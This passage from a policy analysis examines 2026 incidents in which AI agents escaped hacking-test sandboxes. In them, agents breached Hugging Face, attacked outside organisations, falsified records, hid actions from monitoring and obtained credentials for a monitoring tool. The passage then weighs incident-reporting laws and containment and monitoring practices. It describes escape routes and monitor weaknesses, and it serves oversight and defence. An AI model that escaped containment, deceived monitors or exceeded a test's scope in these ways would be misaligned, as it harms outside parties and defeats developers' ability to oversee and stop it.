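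The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out is exempt. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records, and the exemption might not apply because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. OpenAI could still dispute that the episode showed the required increase in risk. It would have had a reasonable case for not reporting, though a cautious company would probably have reported anyway.

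This exception is narrower than the EU's. It exempts only the behaviour that a test was designed to check for, and the law still covers everything else that happens during the test. If an evaluator tests whether a model will disable its monitor and it does, the evaluator need not report it, but a model that disables a monitor during an unrelated programming test might have to be reported.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader definition of an incident, which included a model acting without a user's request if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. That definition would have fit the Hugging Face intrusion well. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes also set its start date at 1 January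 2027, too late to cover any of the 2026 incidents.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A federal bill takes the opposite approach. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. In August, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Lieu's office, quoted him as saying that hacks by AI agents made the bill more urgent.

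The draft that Lieu posted would give developers 15 days to report a "covered incident". The term includes interference with a shutdown, at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended conduct, a model hiding its actions from monitoring, and a loss of control. All of these count only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Without that phrase, OpenAI would probably have had to report, because its agents had hidden what they were doing and pursued a goal nobody had given them.

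The sponsors cited the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason for the bill. Yet an identical event would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency powers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. This is probably because the bill was drafted first. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

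The exclusion may not cover escapes, because the U.S. House of Representatives draft defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and an environment that agents have escaped is arguably no longer controlled. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", and a developer could say that a benchmark like ExploitGym is clearly structured testing. If Congress wants escapes to count, writing that into the bill would be safer.

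### When the deadline starts to run

All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows. OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face on 20 July and announced this the next day, so it met every deadline without being forced to. Counting from the first alert about ExploitGym, on 27 June, would change that conclusion.

| Law | Deadline | Report due, counting from 27 June | Report due, counting from 20 July | Main obstacle to a duty |
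|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | 5 days | 2 July | 25 July | Exemption for testing before release |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 12 July | 4 August | Narrow definition of an incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 30 June | 23 July | Not yet in force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | 12 July | 4 August | Only a bill, and excludes structured testing |

The agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July. A five-day reporting deadline counted from the first alert on 27 June would have expired on 2 July, and a 15-day deadline on 12 July. This comparison is hypothetical, because on 27 June the agents were moving through OpenAI's own network, and none of these laws clearly requires a company to report that. But it suggests that when the deadline starts counting matters more than whether it is five or 15 days.

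A reporting deadline that starts when an organization learns of an incident works well for workplace injuries such as amputations, which an employer can hardly overlook, but a developer can easily overlook a break-in. Even a one-hour deadline for reporting Anthropic's January break-in would not have started until August, when the company learned of it. Such a rule also doesn't reward developers for looking carefully, since those that do only have more to report.

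Victims are poorly placed to make up for gaps in reporting duties. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both companies' cases, the party that caused the incident held the main evidence. Hugging Face couldn't identify its attacker, and some victims of Claude's break-ins learned of them only from Anthropic.

The duties also fall only on developers, so none of these provisions would require an evaluator such as Irregular or AISI to report, even though both ran the machines from which Claude attacked outsiders. In a case like AISI's, where the evaluator learned of the attack first, the developer's deadline would depend on how quickly the evaluator told it.

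### Whether to exempt tests

A good reason to exempt tests is that evaluators deliberately try to make models misbehave, and when they succeed in a sealed environment, the result is a finding rather than an accident. In AISI's simulations, for example, Mythos 5 often attacked fictional outsiders. A law that made each attempt a reportable incident would overwhelm the regulator with reports and penalise the most thorough testers, since a company that ran gentler tests would have less to report.

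Developers might also stop looking for incidents if every discovery led to a fine, because their lawyers might advise against further searches. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching its old runs, which no law required it to do.

But the exemption leaves out the phase in which the 2026 incidents occurred, and it leaves disclosure to the developer's judgement. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who says companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm third parties than those that stay inside their own systems. CNAS wants mandatory reporting that includes internal models. It supports another of Moran's bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which he introduced in June 2026.

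Those who favour an exemption are mostly thinking of bad behaviour inside a sandbox, while their critics are mostly thinking of harm outside it. A law could separate the two by effect, as the injury rule does, and require a report whenever a test reaches a person or system that was not part of it. The Commission official's position comes close to this. It would have covered the incidents at Hugging Face, Irregular and AISI, but not AISI's simulations.

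A reporting rule based only on outside harm would still leave out the most useful warning. When agents took control of OpenAI's package service in June, they had not yet entered Hugging Face, and a report then might have led someone to stop the test. Under the EU code, such an event is a "near miss", meaning a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Developers are expected to consider near misses when they assess risks, but to report them mainly as background to a serious incident.

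Confidential reporting could cover near misses with less burden on developers. A developer would send the regulator a short account within a few days of any loss of containment, even if it had harmed nobody. The regulator would not fine the developer for what it reported on time, but could fine it for reporting late or hiding something. California already keeps incident reports out of its public records, and the Kill Switch draft would do the same at federal level. The draft would also make voluntary disclosure of a violation a factor in setting fines. CNAS suggests extending a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats to cover AI risks, which would remove some legal barriers.

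Even if a regulator keeps an incident report private, the victims should be told. A company whose credentials an agent has stolen needs to know at once so that it can replace them. Protection from fines also shouldn't cover a developer that saw an alarm and let the test continue.

The hardest part is making a promise of leniency believable. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal doubts, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, that this will hold in practice. One regulator's promise does not bind other regulators or the courts. According to Bot Mutiny, since disclosing the intrusion, OpenAI has faced questions from the AI Office, a demand for documents from the US Federal Trade Commission, and a nonprofit's lawsuit under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit. Other developers can see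 what followed disclosure, and a reporting scheme would have to offer them better terms without taking away victims' right to sue.

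## Which isolation practices carry over from robots to AI tests

Reporting duties apply only after a test has gone wrong. Factories rely mainly on measures that work earlier, such as fences and locks. In August 2026, AI developers and evaluators began adopting similar rules. The table compares the two sets of practices.

| Robot practice | Equivalent in an AI test | 2026 case that lacked it | Evidence that it works in AI tests |
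|---|---|---|---|
| Fence with an interlocked gate | Sandbox | OpenAI, where a shared service led out of the sandbox | Anthropic found no escapes when it reviewed recent internal tests |
| Lockout | Cutting network access | Irregular by mistake, AISI by choice | It would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents |
| Trying to start the machine after lockout | Checking the isolation before each evaluation | Irregular | None yet |
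| Reduced speed | Limits on runs, time and tools | OpenAI, where some agents ran for days | Agents with less reasoning used the message board less |
| Enabling switch | Monitor that halts a run | OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI | Tests on old records only |
| Control over restarting | Named people who must approve a restart | OpenAI on 7 July | None yet |
| Exchange of procedures with contractors | Written terms for outside evaluators | Anthropic and Irregular | None yet |

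The last column has little in it partly because most of the AI rules are only a few months old. The evidence for the robot practices is also imprecise, because accident reports can't show how often a fence or lock saved someone.

### Fences and sandboxes

A sandbox, like a fence, protects people outside without requiring them to do anything, but an agent that is stuck on a task may try every opening it can find. A robot doesn't look for gaps in its fence. OSHA notes that a robot's movements are predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same. The gap beside the gate in Michigan was therefore dangerous only to a person who walked through it.

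*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, accounts for this difference by advising organisations to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in a test environment. It also recommends using each environment only once and limiting communication between agents to the intended channels. Both measures would have made the message board at OpenAI harder to set up.

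OpenAI's sandbox had more than one barrier. On 9 July two agents separately took full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. When one of them tried to reach the internet, a second barrier, OpenAI's network controls, blocked it. It got out only by exploiting the shared package service, which was connected to both sides of that barrier.

A shared dependency can make an escape much more likely. In a hypothetical example, two barriers each have a 1% chance of failing during a series of tests. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If both barriers also depend on one service that has a 0.5% chance of letting an agent through, the chance of an escape is at least 1 in 200, or 50 times as high.

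OpenAI is adding two layers of network isolation for high-risk tests, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding computer cluster. It no longer allows these tests to reach the internet, even indirectly through another service. Additional controls are meant to stop a test, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its own sandbox software. It also found several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. This is encouraging, but Anthropic was reviewing its own tests, and its first search in July had missed an incident.

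### Lockout and the ability under test

Lockout keeps a robot from moving by cutting its power, whereas disconnecting a model from the network limits what it can reach but leaves its hacking ability intact. Stopping the model altogether would be closer to lockout, but then testers would have nothing to measure. A hacking test therefore resembles the stage of a robot repair when the technician has removed the locks and turned the power back on.

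Evaluators have to reduce exposure instead of removing the hazard. Anthropic now requires outside organisations to run hacking tests without internet access by default. They should allow an outside connection only to the model's API, and they must keep the API keys out of the agent's environment. An outside evaluator usually can't remove this connection, because the model runs on the developer's computers.

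Developers still need a way to shut a model down completely, and they need to check it just as technicians need to check a lockout. OpenAI missed one version of its research model when it shut down the others, much as a technician can miss a robot's second power supply. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance published on the Australian government's cyber security website, recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures in advance.

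### Checking the isolation

Anthropic now wants evaluators to verify the network settings before every evaluation, which would probably have exposed the fault at Irregular. This robot practice carries over the most directly to AI tests, and it takes very little effort.

Checking for a direct connection would not have been enough at OpenAI, whose sandbox had none. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got out through unknown flaws. Anthropic asks evaluators to use the model itself to look for such flaws. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

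Anthropic recommends testing for escapes at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. As with the robot that hands over a cup, the true escape rate could still be about 3% after 100 attempts without an escape, which would mean 30 escapes in 1,000 runs. Even many failed attempts can't rule out an escape by a later model or by a model given more time.

Testing the enclosure is also risky. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, when asked during a test to break out of a sandbox, succeeded and then took further steps that nobody had requested. Under Anthropic's partner rules, escape tests should therefore run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI to attack control measures only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems.

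OpenAI has used its strongest models to search for weaknesses in the isolation of its training environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. The company resumed frontier training with stronger defences. These findings justify the search, but they also give reason to doubt that it found every weakness.

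Anthropic also wants evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable, since agents often look for improper methods when a target is offline or a task is broken. The car-parts supplier near Detroit had a similar problem, because an operator couldn't calibrate a gauge unless someone first disabled the gate's interlock. In both settings, the people who design the work can create pressure to bypass a safeguard if the job can't be done with it in place.

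It is hard to check whether the most difficult tasks can be solved. ExploitGym had no working solution for some of its tasks, and unsolved tasks are useful for measuring a new model's limits. Giving models a working way to give up may therefore be more dependable than checking that every task is solvable. This was effective in Anthropic's replays, and OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for identifying broken tasks or stopping safely.

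### Limits on runs, time and tools

A robot programmer can teach an arm its movements at low speed and run it faster later. Limiting a model's time or computing budget interferes with a test more than slowing the arm does, because the limit can hide abilities that appear only with a larger budget.

But longer runs also give agents more time to go wrong, as they did at OpenAI. Anthropic's published rules for partners don't limit the length or number of runs.

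As a compromise, evaluators could pause long runs at intervals and read the records before continuing. Locking out a machine ten times takes a technician an afternoon, but evaluators can freeze a model's whole environment and restart it the next morning without losing any progress. They would have to freeze the target too, since Anthropic's research model searched for other machines after its own target shut down.

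Evaluators could also review the first run of a new task before launching the rest. A review after the first of Opus 4.7's four attacks on the same company might have prevented the other three, unless all four happened at once.

Limiting tools and credentials interferes less with the measurement. The Australian guidance recommends restricting agents' permissions and using short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. At OpenAI, replacing the shared login with separate ones that expired after each run would have made it harder for agents to build on one another's access, without necessarily making the hacking tasks harder.

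### Monitors that stop a run

An enabling switch stops the robot unless the programmer keeps holding it. Most AI tests, by contrast, have kept running unless someone noticed a problem and intervened. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards.

Anthropic's partner rules now require a monitor that follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run. Evaluators must tell the monitor what the exercise permits, because an attack on the practice target looks much like an attack on anyone else. If the model goes beyond what is permitted, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they take effect.

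OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have tools. For models in its more capable Astra class, the rule covers any use with tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Software can do a lot in thirty minutes, even though that is a short time for people. According to The Decoder, the agents took 17,600 actions at Hugging Face over two and a half days, or about 290 an hour. At that rate, they would have taken nearly 150 more during a half-hour investigation.

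The rule might still have helped on 19 July. A pause half an hour after that day's first alert would have come more than two hours before the agents read the company's stored secrets, according to OpenAI's log. But the pause would have had to take effect quickly. OpenAI is now developing a way to halt all tests of a given type at once.

The problem on 27 June was the decision to let the run continue, not the speed of the response. Under the new rule, responders would have had to show that the alert was false to let the run continue, and the alert was real. OpenAI is also working on ending a test automatically if nobody answers an alert, which would work more like an enabling switch.

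All this depends on the monitor detecting the right things. OpenAI's favourable estimate for its current system and its finding that a separate reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions both come from tests on old records. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the effectiveness of many monitoring techniques is poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

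Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 suggests that a monitor can become less effective when it sees the model's reasoning. The monitor flagged about 50% of actions without the reasoning and 1% with it. If the flags had been evenly spread, a monitor that ended the run at its first flag would have allowed about two actions without the reasoning and 100 with it. Evaluators may therefore need a second monitor that sees only the actions, since reasoning that reveals a bad plan in one run can make a bad action look innocent in another.

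The monitor also has to be out of the agents' reach. OpenAI found that its agents' attempts to falsify records had not changed the logs its monitors use, but the agents did obtain credentials for one monitoring tool. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers have tightened containment quickly since the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do.

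### Permission to restart

OpenAI had no equivalent of a technician's personal lock when it restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, before the managers handling the incident understood what the agents had been doing.

The rebuilt service may also have looked safer than it was. On 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but about 35 hours after the last one, an agent succeeded by another method. A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a repair has worked. Two normal cycles were similarly weak evidence for the American worker who entered a group of robots during the third.

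NIST, NSA and CISA now advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. OpenAI is specifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, and it decides separately whether to resume each type of work. Anthropic kept some high-risk training environments closed until staff could review them by hand.

Someone who can dismiss a warning has almost as much power as someone who can restart a test. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments, which kept those environments in use too long. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing these warnings. OpenAI's rule about alerts serves the same purpose by making stopping the default when staff are unsure.

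None of these rules fully replaces the personal lock. A robot technician with a lock on the switch can veto a restart that would endanger them, but outsiders have no such veto over an AI test. A developer could give a veto to an independent assessor, or to security staff with no stake in the test results, but whoever held it would be acting for outsiders who did not choose them.

The US agencies also recommend setting up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents. These would help a victim who knows which company's agent is responsible, but Hugging Face would not have known whom to contact.

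### Terms for outside evaluators

Factories and their contractors have to exchange lockout procedures, whereas Anthropic and Irregular had not established whether the test machines were online. Anthropic had spent months strengthening its own systems, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. But it acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

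Since then, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to the new practices. These apply wherever a partner uses its own sandbox, agents or supporting software, and Anthropic says it also follows them internally. With these commitments in place, it has resumed hacking tests by outside organisations. Those that need internet access must work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a test run that goes beyond its scope.

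The practices also require every prompt to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions. A prompt can say "You should not access the internet" but not "You do not have internet access", because the instruction stays valid if someone misconfigures the settings, as happened at Irregular, while the factual claim becomes false.

The replays of Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 give this rule some support, since prohibitions worked much better than facts about the target. But Mythos 5 sometimes attacked anyway, so evaluators also need barriers that work when a model ignores its instructions.

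The published practices do not specify how Anthropic will check that partners comply, how soon a partner must report an incident, or who must inform the victims, all of which a contract should cover. OpenAI promised in August to review these matters for its own evaluators, including how they handle credentials, when they must stop a test, and how they report incidents. It also planned to discuss common practices with other developers, evaluators and national institutes.

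Common rules would be useful because developers share evaluators. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all attacked outside organisations during tests at Irregular. If each developer negotiates different terms, the evaluator must maintain several sets of procedures. But a mistake in a single standard would expose all the developers at once.

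Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access in pre-release tests. The company promised a public white paper on secure evaluations but gave no publication date, according to The Record. It had apparently not released the paper by early December. Woodward said of Irregular's August post that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." He objected that it named nobody responsible for the repairs and gave outsiders no criteria for checking them.

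Governments have so far not made such practices compulsory. The US practices are voluntary, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers, although its work could later inform formal standards. The guidance sets no penalty for an evaluator that ignores it, though the evaluator may lose a client.

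### Substitutes for live access

Irregular told CyberScoop that controlled internet access is "at times critical for realistic evaluations". That depends on what the model needs the connection for, and several common uses have substitutes.

Downloads are the easiest to replace. Evaluators can store software packages and web pages inside the sandbox, where an agent can read them without an outside connection. OpenAI has built offline environments for training and testing, and it lets high-risk work use only a service that stores copies of web pages. Some agents will fail because a tool or a recent page is missing. Evaluators can reduce these failures by recording the requests that the sandbox refuses, adding what was missing and rerunning the test. They can also leave published answers out of the stored pages. Kimi K3 found such answers through its unintended connection to GitHub.

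For websites that an agent would write to as well as read, testers can provide copies instead of the real ones. A sandbox could contain a working imitation of GitHub, with invented projects and maintainers played by other models or by staff. However, a model may recognise the imitation, as GPT-6 Astra usually did in AISI's simulations, and behave differently. A copy that runs real software might give fewer clues than responses written by another AI, but it takes more work to build.

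Adding a second sandbox around the first has the least effect on the measurement. The agent's inner environment stays the same, so its score should be about the same, and an agent that breaks out of the first sandbox reaches the second instead of the internet. The second sandbox mainly requires money and engineering time. The two should use different software where possible, because the same flaw might otherwise let the agent out of both.

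Some exposure will remain. A simulation can't fully show how a model would perform against human defenders who notice an intrusion and respond, or against online services that change from day to day. To test these, evaluators could use the network of a company that has agreed to take part, as human security testers do, but they would still have to keep the agent out of the networks of companies that haven't agreed. Escape tests also must use a model that might escape, even if everything around it is simulated.

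The size of the loss in accuracy is unclear because none of the organisations involved appears to have published scores for the same model on the same tasks with live and with copied access. Until someone does, a developer can assume that the model is more capable than its offline score suggests and choose safeguards accordingly. That might delay a release or block some harmless requests, but the delays and refusals would affect the developer and its customers rather than strangers on the internet.

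### Better-behaved models

Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 give developers some reason to hope that they will need less containment as their models get better at staying within bounds. In a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%.

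This is a large improvement, and such restraint is a useful extra barrier, but it is too weak to be the only one. If the scenarios were independent, the chance of at least one violation would pass 50% after 23 scenarios for Mythos 5.2, compared with two for Mythos 5. These scenarios were designed to tempt the model, so the rate in ordinary tests is probably much lower, but developers run ordinary tests many thousands of times.

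The 3.1% figure may also make the model look better than it is. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In 96% of cases in AISI's tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If the model is more careful when it suspects a test of its conduct, it may be less careful in a hacking exercise that it takes to be only a measure of skill. But the suspicion may have made no difference, and the 3.1% figure alone isn't enough to tell.

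Evaluators learn how well a model behaves by testing it, so they can't use the result to justify weaker containment in the first tests. Good behaviour in the finished model is also weak evidence of how versions without safety training, which Anthropic uses for some capability tests, will behave. The Australian guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. If the outer barriers stay in place, a good record might justify giving a particular model a little more access in later tests, just as a factory raises a robot's speed after checking its program.
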